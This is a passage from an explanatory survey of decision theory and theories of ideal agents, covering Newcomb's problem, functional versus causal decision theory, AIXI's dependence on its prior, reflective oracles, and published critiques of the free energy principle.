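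Abram Demski, who works on related theories, replied that we should judge her policy by the odds before the prediction. People who would take the left box save $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. In his view, the woman with the bomb resembles a gambler who took a bet at very good odds and lost. Some of the case's persuasiveness may also come from how hard such odds are to imagine. Taking the left box is the better policy only if she considers burning to death less bad than losing $10²⁶, which is far more money than exists. If she considers it worse, then under functional decision theory she should pay the $100.

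But the woman can still take the other box, whereas a gambler who has lost can't recover her stake. The reply therefore works only for someone who already accepts that the woman should choose the best policy rather than the best action now. Parfit's example of the driver makes this easier to accept. A man who always chooses the better of two certain outcomes would refuse to pay the driver $1,000 once he was safe, so the driver, predicting this, would have left him to die in the desert.

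### When do two processes compute the same function?

A functional decision theorist has to know which parts of the world depend on her decision procedure. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If "−" means the same there as it does here, the machine computes a different function from ours. If it marks positive numbers there, the two machines compute the same function and differ only in notation. MacAskill argues that nothing in the machines themselves determines whether they compute the same function, and that the same is true of a woman and a predictor who simulates her.

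One answer is that notation doesn't matter. If the woman's procedure outputs "two boxes" and a French simulation outputs "deux boîtes", the predictor will still leave box B empty, and we can match the outputs by what he does with them. This works when we know how the predictor uses his simulation, but it doesn't give a general test. MacAskill points out that on most accounts of computation, a physical process carries out many computations at once. If part of the American economy happened to match the woman's procedure under some interpretation, she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

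Many predictors don't simulate the agent. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Functional decision theory then seems to recommend taking both boxes, although the evidence for taking one may be as strong as it is with a simulation. Levinstein and Soares accept that recommendation in a similar case, where the predictor looks only at eye colour. This makes sense, since the agent's decision has no influence on her eye colour. But it doesn't settle what the theory recommends in the cases in between, such as when the predictor has read her diary and has a rough idea of how she thinks.

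There is also a mathematical difficulty. If the procedure outputs "one box", it does so as a matter of logic, so "the procedure outputs two boxes" is a contradiction, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,337. Schwarz notes that everything follows from a contradiction. The usual rules of proof would therefore let us derive that if the procedure recommended two boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

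Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial must be contradictory. People also have some sense of how others' predictions depend on their own choices. To give definite answers, the theory needs a diagram of what depends on the decision procedure, just as causal theory needs a diagram of causes. Pearl worked out how to infer causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for these logical dependencies. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Until someone solves it, the theory gives clear answers only where we already know the right diagram, as with twins and perfect simulations.

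### How philosophers divide

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers whether they would take one box or two. Of the 1,071 who answered, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards one, and 31% gave another answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. A further 714 skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it.

Specialists are less divided. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. The survey doesn't show how many of the one-boxers accept evidential theory, functional theory or neither. The majority for two boxes is some evidence for causal theory, because specialists know the arguments best. But people who find two-boxing absurd may be less likely to specialise in a field where most experts recommend it.

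### Does any rule do best?

Yudkowsky and Soares want to settle the question by results, since people who follow functional decision theory get rich in Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists have long answered that the predictor rewards irrationality. The disagreement is clearer when both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in box B if he expects the player to leave the $1,000 in the other box after seeing the million. Under functional decision theory the player should leave the $1,000, while under causal theory the player should take it.

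| | Functional | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the prediction | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Result if box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Result if box B is empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, the causal decision theorist never does worse than someone whose boxes have the same contents. Her average payoff is far lower, though, because one of her boxes is almost always empty. Which theory does best therefore depends on whether we compare people who face the same boxes or people who face the same predictor, and the two sides disagree about which comparison to use.

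Asking which action is better whatever else is true doesn't avoid the problem either, because we still have to decide what to hold fixed when we compare the actions. Causal theorists hold the prediction fixed, while functional theorists hold fixed the match between the prediction and the choice.

For any rule, one can also design a predictor who punishes its followers. A predictor could, for example, pay a million dollars only to followers of evidential theory. Even the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet would do well if a predictor rewarded it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no rule wins everywhere. They claim only that theirs does at least as well as its rivals in *fair* problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends on how she behaves in the problem, not on the reasoning behind it.

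They acknowledge that this definition doesn't yet work. Suppose a computer that runs functional decision theory picks one of two buttons, and anyone who then picks the same button pays a fine. The fine depends only on what people do, so the game seems fair. But a functional decision theorist who reasons exactly as the computer does will always pay the fine, while others may avoid it. Schwarz adds that causal theorists could call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the outcome depends on what is already in box B, which the woman can't control.

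A causal decision theorist can agree that it would be better to *be* a one-boxer. If she hears about the experiment before the predictor makes his prediction, she will bind herself to take one box, because this will cause him to fill it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory that advises people to stop following it can't be right. MacAskill sees no conflict, because the best character to have and the best action to take are different things. A person might do well to become someone who always keeps promises, even if keeping a particular promise is a mistake.

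This distinction matters less to an engineer writing a decision procedure for a machine, because the machine's later actions will follow from the procedure she chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face such problems often, since programs are easier to copy and predict than people. But even an engineer who cares only about results has to know which predictors the machine will meet, how they predict, and how much computing power the machine will have. MacAskill expects the best procedure for a real agent to be much messier than any of the three theories.

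## Does AIXI define the ideal learning agent?

The decision theories above differ over how an agent should use its probabilities, but none explains where the probabilities should come from. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* filled this gap with the agent now called AIXI. AIXI starts out knowing only that a computer could simulate its environment. Hutter argued that it was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

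### Weighting every program

Hutter built on Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Suppose we have to predict the next digit of a binary sequence and know only that some computer program produces it. Solomonoff gave every possible program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) relates this rule to Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations, and to Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the evidence.

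Suppose the sequence begins 010101. A 10-bit program might print 01 forever, while a 20-bit program prints 010101 and then only zeros. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, so we should expect the eighth digit to be 1. If it is 0, we discard the shorter program and keep the longer one.

This method makes at most *K* mistakes if the true program has *K* bits. At each step, we predict whichever digit has more weight behind it, so each mistake discards at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less, because no valid program is the beginning of another, and it never falls below the true program's weight of 2^(−*K*).

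A program's length depends on the language it is written in, but a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one general-purpose language to another. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, switching languages raises the maximum number of mistakes by at most about 1,000, which is small for a predictor that runs forever.

### From prediction to action

AIXI applies the same weights to environments that respond to what the agent does. At step *t* the agent takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a percept *e*ₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward *r*ₜ. The combined weight of all the programs that fit a course of events is

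ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₘ | *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum runs over every program *p* whose output begins with the percepts *e*₁…*e*ₘ when its input is the actions *a*₁…*a*ₘ. AIXI then chooses

*a*ₜ = arg max[*a*ₜ] Σ[*e*ₜ] max[*a*ₜ₊₁] Σ[*e*ₜ₊₁] … max[*a*ₘ] Σ[*e*ₘ] (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ) ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₘ | *a*₁…*a*ₘ).

The square brackets show which variable each maximum or sum runs over, *m* is the last step of the agent's life, and "arg max" means the action that gives the maximum. The formula is easiest to read from the right. For each possible future, AIXI multiplies the total reward by the weight of the programs that predict that future. At the final step, it sums these products over the percepts it might receive and picks the action with the highest total. It then does the same for each earlier step, back to the present, assuming that it will choose this way at every later step.

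The formula contains no separate rule for learning. The percepts up to step *t* − 1 have already happened, so only programs that reproduce them contribute to the sum. This is Bayes's rule without the usual division by the total weight. That division would scale every action's score equally, so omitting it doesn't change which action AIXI chooses.

Suppose a machine has two buttons, and a miniature AIXI considers only three programs for it. Real programs would be much longer.

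| Program | Length | Probability | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 4/7 | Pays 0.6 | Pays nothing |
| B | 4 bits | 2/7 | Pays 0.6 | Pays 1 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/7 | Pays 0.6 | Pays nothing and breaks the machine for good |

The probabilities are the weights 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 divided by their sum. With 10 presses left, always pressing the left button earns 6. Trying the right button once and then using whichever is better earns 5.4 if A is true, 10 if B is true and nothing if C is true. The average is 5.94, so the agent stays with the left button. With 20 presses left, the averages are 12 for staying and 12.23 for trying the right button, so it explores. AIXI doesn't need a separate reward for novelty, because it explores whenever it expects the resulting information to increase its total reward.

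### What the theorems establish

Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence. An agent with policy π scores

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(ν)) *V*(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν, *K*(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, and *V*(π, ν) is the reward that π can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. They meant this to capture an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A program that can only play chess will score badly.

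AIXI has the highest possible score almost by definition, because the score is the same weighted average that AIXI maximises. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lists other results in its favour. As AIXI gains experience, its forecasts of the reward its own policy will earn become accurate. It is also *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. If a Bayesian agent considers only a certain class of environments in which it can recover from any mistake, and grows more and more patient, it will eventually act as well as if it had known the environment from the start.

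AIXI considers all computable environments, however, and in some of them mistakes are permanent.

### A language that prevents learning

Suppose we describe the two-button machine in a different programming language, in which program B takes 5 bits and program C takes 4. B now has a probability of 1/7 and C of 2/7. If there are many presses left, trying the right button earns an average of about 0.49 per press, compared with 0.6 for staying with the left, so the agent presses left. The left button pays 0.6 under all three programs, so pressing it never changes their probabilities, and the agent will never try the right button, even with a million presses left. If B is true, it will miss out on 0.4 at every press.

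Leike and Hutter proved that the full AIXI can get stuck in the same way. For any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, they define a punishing environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of all programs while the agent follows π, but gives no more reward once the agent does anything else. They construct a new mixture that gives the punishing environment a weight of ½ and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Some programming language produces this mixture.

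While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so no observation can change the odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the punishing environment. If the agent departs from π, it can expect at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 1%, of the maximum reward. It will therefore follow π as long as the expected reward for doing so is more than 1% of the maximum. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. If π gets every third digit right, AIXI may follow π forever, even though it could earn more by tossing a coin.

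A predictor doesn't have this problem because it sees the next digit whatever it guesses, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

Nobody has found a satisfactory way to distinguish natural languages from ones that, like Leike and Hutter's bad language, seem contrived. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank languages by how easily they simulate each other, and found that the ranking he wanted doesn't exist. Another suggestion is to allow only languages that a short translator can convert to and from some standard language. We would still have to choose the standard, and the rule wouldn't exclude much. With ε = 0.01, Leike and Hutter's language needs only 7 extra bits to run an ordinary program. Translating the other way takes a longer program, but its only large parts are the descriptions of the standard language and the policy π, and "do nothing" is a short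 policy.

These results also undermine the measure of intelligence. If we build AIXI with one language and score it with another, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, and for some languages doing nothing scores almost as well as AIXI. Pareto optimality is trivial because every policy has it. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment rewards the policy forever and gives the rival nothing from the moment they first differ. Hutter originally called his theory "parameterless", but Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it "nearly" parameter-free. The choice of language is a large exception to that description.

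One remedy is to make the agent explore more than maximizing its expected reward would require, as Leike and Hutter's BayesExp agent does. In every computable environment, whatever the language, its average shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks to zero. But "achievable" means achievable from the agent's present situation. If program C is true and the agent has pressed the right button, it will never receive reward again, so every policy is equally good and the shortfall is zero.

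*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proved a similar result for AIQI, a new agent that doesn't model its environment. AIQI predicts how much reward will follow each action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. It eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable reward, provided the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. This standard, too, ignores opportunities the agent has already destroyed.

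No method of learning can remove this dilemma. The only way to find out whether the right button gives a reward of 1 or breaks the machine is to press it, and whether pressing it is wise depends on how likely each possibility was beforehand. AIXI is therefore ideal only relative to a prior. That prior depends on the choice of a general-purpose programming language, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one such language to another.

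### Approximations and current AI

AIXI can't be built because computing its weights requires knowing which programs will keep producing output and which will run forever without producing any more, and no program can always determine this. Hutter defined a computable version that considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per move, but it needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps for each move. That is more than 10³⁰ × *t* steps when *l* is only 100.

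In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, which replaced both halves of the formula with practical approximations. Their agent used a mixture of simple models that predict the next bit from the last few, rather than all programs, and sampled possible futures at random rather than examining every one. The same agent learned to play noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simplified Pac-Man without being told the rules. These problems are small by today's standards, but the experiment showed that at least a crude version of AIXI works.

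AIXI has had little influence on the development of current AI systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) concedes that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, even though Hutter and Legg are among the paper's co-authors. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a modern combustion engine.

Genewein and colleagues see a connection between AIXI and how developers train language models. A model learns to give high probability to the next word in a huge collection of text. A word with probability *q* takes about −log₂ *q* bits to encode, so better prediction means shorter encodings. Training can therefore be viewed as a limited form of the compression that Solomonoff's theory takes to its extreme. Adding search and planning to the trained model would complete the AIXI recipe. Genewein and colleagues think this gives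 some support to the idea that present methods could achieve a great deal, but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". The connection was also made partly in hindsight, since developers found that the method worked without needing the theory.

### An agent outside its world

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter the player's mind. AIXI must likewise treat its own decision procedure as outside the environment, because it considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI. This is one case of a more general difficulty with agents that are part of the world they reason about.

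The difficulty matters most when there are several agents. If two AIXIs interact, each is part of the other's environment, so each has to learn an environment that its prior excludes, and the theorems about accurate forecasts no longer apply.

Game theorists had already met this obstacle. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game will learn to predict each other if each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a *grain of truth*. It is hard to meet with a large set of strategies, because the set must also contain the best responses of players who expect strategies from that set.

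*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It starts with the set of strategies "cooperate until round *t* or until the other player defects, then defect forever", for every *t* including infinity. A player who expects the other to use one of these strategies will do best by using one too, so the set has a grain of truth. If we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set. Making the players' hypotheses richer also makes their best strategies more complicated.

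### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solved this problem with *reflective oracles*. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions that ordinary programs can't answer. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "Will this program output 1 with probability greater than ½?", even if the program itself consults the oracle.

This seems to invite a paradox, which the oracle avoids because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the one in the question. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle tosses a fair coin instead, the program outputs 1 half of the time, and both answers are permissible.

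Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to define a set of policies that includes every computable policy and the best responses of Bayesian agents that expect policies from that set. An ordinary program can't compute the oracle but can approximate it with guesses that improve over time, though nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. No method is known to approximate AIXI this well.

Agents that can predict one another don't necessarily act well. In an unknown environment, a Bayesian agent may avoid a harmless action forever because it expects disaster. Leike and colleagues therefore used *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. They proved that such agents approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which none could gain more than a small amount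 by changing its policy alone. This can still be a bad outcome, since two players who defect against each other forever are also in equilibrium.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. That problem concerns ordinary Bayesian players who know the rules of the game but not each other's strategies. They supplied the missing proof and constructed an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

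### Agents that predict themselves

A simpler way to put AIXI inside its world would be to have it predict both its own actions and its percepts with a single set of programs. Wyeth and Hutter tested this idea in an environment that copies each action back to the agent as a percept. They proved that for some sequences of actions the predictor never becomes reliably confident of the copying rule, even though the rule is obvious. An imagined adversary chooses these sequences, however, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. A standard adjustment that makes the predictor's probabilities add up to 1 fixes the problem in every deterministic environment.

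*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with oracles. Its agents consider whole universes, each containing both the agent and its surroundings. One version uses reflective oracles, and another uses a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictions. The new oracle stays closer to Solomonoff's theory, but it limits how many steps ahead the agent can plan, though this limit can grow with time.

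These agents can cooperate in the dilemma of the identical twins. A program for a universe with two copies of the same agent can describe the agent once and use the description twice, so it is shorter than a program for two unrelated agents of similar complexity. Solomonoff's weights are therefore higher for universes in which agents resemble each other. An agent that accounts for this will treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that its twin will cooperate, as evidential decision theory recommends. Meulemans and colleagues proved that Solomonoff's weights link agents to their surroundings in this way whatever the programming language.

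They present this as a reason for a rational agent to reason evidentially, but the argument seems weaker than that. It shows that simplicity makes one's own choices good evidence about similar agents. A causal decision theorist can accept this evidence and still deny that it is a reason to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues also point out that an ordinary agent, which doesn't count itself as part of the world, can learn to cooperate by coming to believe that its action *causes* the other player to copy it. This belief is false, but neither player will discover the mistake if both always cooperate.

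Modeling the agent as part of its world doesn't prevent unfounded fears either. Meulemans and colleagues define a type of equilibrium in which every agent does what it thinks best and sees nothing that contradicts its beliefs. They prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is such an equilibrium for some beliefs. It is enough for each agent to believe that doing anything else would be catastrophic.

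Embedded versions of AIXI still have unlimited computing time. Wyeth and Hutter consider this the most serious limitation of the reflective-oracle approach, because it leaves unclear what such an agent would do if it could improve its own program.

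## Does the free energy principle follow from physics?

Karl Friston's free energy principle starts with the physical world, whereas AIXI starts with an ideal reasoner that theorists then have to fit into that world. According to the principle, we can describe any system that stays distinct from its surroundings as if it were forming beliefs about them. Friston and his colleagues have tried to derive this from the mathematics of random motion, but critics have found gaps in several steps of the derivation.

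### Surprise and free energy

Suppose a model gives a probability *p*(*x*, *z*) to every combination of an observation *x* and a hidden state *z*. Adding over all hidden states gives *p*(*x*), the probability of the observation. The observation's surprise is −ln *p*(*x*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

We also need a way to measure how far a belief *q*(*z*) is from some other distribution *r*(*z*). The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* does this:

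D(*q* ‖ *r*) = Σ *q*(*z*) ln[*q*(*z*) / *r*(*z*)].

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Variational free energy is a similar sum, with the model's joint probability in the denominator:

*F* = Σ *q*(*z*) ln[*q*(*z*) / *p*(*x*, *z*)].

Since *p*(*x*, *z*) = *p*(*z* | *x*)*p*(*x*), we can split the logarithm in two:

*F* = D(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *x*)) − ln *p*(*x*).

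Free energy is therefore the surprise plus the distance between the belief and the correct Bayesian answer, *p*(*z* | *x*). That distance can't be negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and the two are equal when the belief is exactly right.

In the earlier example, a sensor read "cold" in a room that could be cold or warm. The joint probability of that reading was 0.45 with a cold room and 0.10 with a warm one, so the reading had a total probability of 0.55 and a surprise of 0.598.

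| Belief that the room is cold | Free energy | Distance from the correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.857 | 0.260 |
| 70% | 0.639 | 0.041 |
| 82% | 0.598 | 0.000 |
| 95% | 0.675 | 0.077 |

An agent that starts at 50% and keeps reducing its free energy will end up at 82%, as Bayes's rule requires. Changing its belief cannot bring its free energy below 0.598. To get lower, the agent would need a less surprising reading, which it might be able to bring about by acting.

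We can't calculate surprise directly or do exact Bayesian updating when there are too many hidden states to add up. If we restrict the belief to a simple form, we can often calculate its free energy and reduce it step by step. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, trace this method to the physicist Richard Feynman's work in the 1950s and to the Helmholtz machine, a learning program by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton.

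The identity holds for any model and any belief. Tanabe (2026) points out in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* that it is therefore no evidence that a physical system contains a model, updates beliefs or minimises free energy. Friston uses an argument from physics to try to connect the identity to physical systems.

### The argument from physics

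The argument has six steps.

1. *Random dynamics.* Let *w* be a list of all the variables that describe a system and its surroundings. They change at the rate *f*(*w*) plus random noise, where *f* is a fixed rule.
2. *A steady state.* After a long time, the probability *p*(*w*) of finding the variables in any particular state stops changing. If *S*(*w*) = −ln *p*(*w*) is the surprise of a state, we can then write *f* = −Γ∇*S* + *Q*∇*S*. Here ∇*S* is the direction in which surprise rises fastest, and Γ is the strength of the noise. The term with Γ pushes the system towards more probable states, which stops the noise from scattering it. The term with *Q*, called the *solenoidal* flow, carries the system around among equally probable states, as a marble might circle the inside of a bowl.
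3. *A partition.* We divide the variables into external, sensory, active and internal ones. Internal variables don't directly influence external or sensory ones, and external variables don't directly influence internal or active ones.
4. *A Markov blanket.* Once we know the sensory and active variables, the internal ones tell us nothing more about the external ones, and vice versa.
5. *A mapping.* For each state of the blanket, there is an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If different blanket states always have different average internal states, we can match each of those averages with a distribution and call that distribution a belief.
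6. *As-if inference.* On average, the internal and active variables move towards lower surprise, and so approximately towards lower free energy. They therefore look as if they were inferring the external states and acting on them.

*Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) applies this to a mercury thermometer. The air temperature is external, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb is sensory, the mercury's volume is active, and the height of the column is internal. If we know the volume, also knowing the air temperature doesn't help us predict the height. Each average height corresponds to a range of likely air temperatures, so we can say that the column "infers" how warm the air is. Inference in this sense is not enough to make something an agent.

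Friston and his colleagues developed this argument in stages. Between 2006 and 2010, they reasoned informally that an organism can survive in only a few of the conditions it might encounter. A fish, for example, must stay in water. They concluded that an organism must keep its surprise low on average, and that it can do so by minimising free energy. In 2013 Friston tried to derive this behaviour from random dynamics. His *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) and related papers changed which variables encode the belief, and *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) replaced states at a moment with paths through time.

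| Version | What carries the belief | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | The state of the brain | Organisms must avoid surprise to survive |
| 2013 | The internal state at each moment | A steady state and the partition |
| 2019 | The most likely internal state, given the blanket | A steady state and a Markov blanket |
| Path-based | The most likely internal path, given the blanket's path | A Markov blanket between whole paths |

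These differences matter because an objection to one version may not apply to another.

### Does a boundary make a Markov blanket?

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) proves that neither the partition nor the blanket guarantees the other, by constructing systems that have one without the other. Even if the inside and the outside of a cell affect each other only through its membrane, they may not be independent given the state of the membrane.

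Consider a simplified cell whose membrane temperature wanders randomly around an average. The inside of the cell and the water outside each drift towards the membrane's temperature, with random disturbances of their own. If the membrane was unusually warm a minute ago, both the inside and the water will still be a little warmer than usual, even if the membrane has since cooled. A warm inside is therefore evidence of warm water, whatever the membrane's temperature is now. If all three respond at the same rate and have equally strong noise, the correlation between inside and outside, given the membrane's current temperature, is 0.2. If the inside and the water respond to the membrane only a tenth as strongly, it is about 0.0025.

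Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied this problem in general for linear systems, which they chose as the simplest systems in which the principle could apply. In a linear system, each variable changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of all the variables, plus noise. If the variables influence each other only weakly and one counts only the direct effects of these influences, the blanket holds. Once one also counts their combined effects in pairs, the inside and the outside become dependent, as in the cell, unless the effects happen to cancel or the influences run in a one-way circle from external to sensory to internal to active variables and back to external. With stronger influences, even the circle generally fails to produce a blanket, and only perfectly symmetric influences still guarantee one.

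The argument also requires that no solenoidal flow link different parts of the system, since otherwise the average flow doesn't follow the slope of free energy. Aguilera and colleagues found that this condition is even more restrictive, because each part would have to influence its neighbour exactly as strongly as the neighbour influences it. Living things are rarely like this, because they regulate what they take in and expel. Biehl and colleagues noticed that if a system has the partition but no such flows, its sensory variables can't directly influence its internal ones, which makes it doubtful whether "sensory" is still the right name.

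In their reply, Friston and colleagues accept that the partition doesn't imply the blanket. They say that the principle applies only to systems with both, and that early papers didn't make this explicit. They also allow solenoidal flow between internal and active variables, as in the rhythm of breathing, and between external and sensory ones, as when sound vibrates an eardrum. They think the arrangement that troubled Biehl and colleagues may be common. In a bacterium, for example, the surface could be sensory and the protein filaments beneath it active, so the surface would affect the interior only through the filaments.

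This answers the charge that the principle contradicts itself, but it makes the principle less general. Friston and colleagues still describe it as covering anything that reaches a steady state away from equilibrium, where energy keeps flowing through it. But they define a "thing" as something with a Markov blanket, and the partition alone doesn't provide one. Biologists have to investigate whether a particular cell or brain has a blanket.

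Another reply is that a blanket may not have to be perfect. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites work showing that the probability of finding a Markov blanket somewhere in a system approaches 1 as the system gains variables. That work counts "soft" blankets, which allow some dependence between the states they separate. The small correlation in the weakly coupled cell suggests that such blankets could be common. But if a blanket is imperfect, the conclusions about inference hold only approximately, and someone has to show that the error stays small. A blanket somewhere in a large system also may not surround the part we want to call an agent.

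### Does free energy predict what a system does?

Even with a perfect blanket, the argument has to connect an average rate of change to the way a system actually changes. In the simplified cell, suppose the membrane is 1°C warmer than usual. On average, the inside is then half a degree warmer than usual, which is half a degree cooler than the membrane, so it is warming at half a degree per minute. But the membrane is cooling toward its usual temperature at 1°C per minute, so the most likely inside temperature given the membrane's temperature at each moment is falling at half a degree per minute. Using the average rate of warming to predict how this most likely temperature changes would give even the wrong direction.

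Aguilera and colleagues found the same reversal of sign in their equations. They then simulated a system with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, and influences of strength ±0.1. The true course of the most likely external state soon diverged from the course it would take if it followed the free energy slope. The same thing happened in a version they chose to favour the theory, in which the noise was only 0.001 and the system observed its environment without affecting it. Small errors accumulated in the prediction, so the predicted course wandered while the real one kept returning to its average. In weakly coupled systems, the approximation works only if there is no noise and the system has no effect on its surroundings.

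Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept these results. They agree that the average of a flow generally isn't the flow of the average, and blame misleading notation in a 2020 paper for suggesting otherwise. But they deny that the free energy principle depends on this mistake. They say the principle relates the average flow to a slope and "says nothing about whether systems actually do really minimise free energy gradients".

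Aguilera and colleagues had anticipated this weaker reading and thought it made the principle largely uninformative about behaviour. They compare it to the claim that a population's actions maximise reproductive success on average, which is very little help in predicting what one animal will do next. They also describe a system that spirals towards a resting point while its average flow, calculated separately for each blanket state, points away from it. The average can therefore mislead even about the general direction in which the system moves. Friston and colleagues reply that neuroscientists routinely average many responses to the same stimulus. This is a fair defence of averaging, but it doesn't show that this particular average is useful.

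Heins (2022), in *Particular flows and attracting sets*, reports a more favourable result. He agrees that the average internal flow doesn't generally follow the slope of free energy, but shows that it can do so without complete symmetry. He examined a linear system with one external, one blanket and one internal variable. As long as no solenoidal flow links the external variable to the blanket, the internal and blanket variables together move down the slope, whether or not the internal variable has its most likely value. Solenoidal flow between the blanket and internal variables doesn't prevent this, however strong it is, but in a system this small it comes with a direct influence between the external and internal variables that bypasses the blanket. Heins suspects that the result extends to systems with separate sensory and active variables, but he didn't prove it.

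### Whose belief is it?

Friston argued in 2013 that the internal state encodes a belief and that this belief equals the correct Bayesian answer. Biehl and colleagues refuted both claims. They found systems with a partition and a blanket in which no belief encoded by the internal state alone gives the right dynamics. In other systems, such a belief exists but can be arbitrarily far from the Bayesian answer.

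Friston and colleagues concede that the distance between the system's belief and the correct Bayesian answer has no upper limit, but say that its size doesn't matter. If the distance is the same everywhere, free energy has the same slopes as surprise, just as a hill keeps its slopes if we raise it by ten metres. A system that reduces free energy will then move exactly as it would if it reduced surprise. But they admit that nothing guarantees a constant distance. We could instead define the belief as the correct Bayesian answer. The inference would then be exact by definition, so we couldn't use it to judge how well the system infers, and we would have no independent account of how the internal states encode the belief.

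The counterexamples don't apply to the 2019 version, in which the *most likely* internal state carries the belief, but Biehl and colleagues raise a different problem for it. The most likely internal state depends only on the state of the blanket, so anyone who knows the blanket's state can work out the belief without looking inside. The actual internal state may be quite different, and it is never a better predictor of the outside than the blanket is. In the thermometer, someone who knows the volume of the mercury learns nothing more about the air from the height of the column, so it is unclear why we should say that the column carries the belief.

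In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston explains that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence, which we can interpret in more than one way. He compares it to treating the moon as a sphere, which describes its orbit exactly but leaves out the craters that matter for landing there. He believes that at a suitable scale the activity of groups of neurons is likewise exactly a process of inference. But we accept the spherical moon because it gives the right orbit. The inference interpretation needs a similar success, and an equivalence can't provide one because it gives the same predictions as the physical description it translates.

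### Two senses of "Markov blanket"

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for statistical models. In a doctor's model, the Markov blanket of "flu" consists of the causes of flu, its symptoms and the other causes of those symptoms. Once she knows all of these for a patient, nothing else in the model will help her work out whether the patient has flu. Being part of the blanket doesn't make a symptom such as fever a physical boundary of the disease.

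Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, distinguish these *Pearl blankets* from *Friston blankets*, which are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and the world. Philosophers have used Friston blankets to argue about where the mind ends. Bruineberg and colleagues think the evidence supports only Pearl blankets, which can't settle such questions, and that Friston blankets require strong assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply. A variable's statistical blanket depends on which other variables the modeller included, so we need a reason to think those are the right variables before we can treat the blanket as an organism's boundary.

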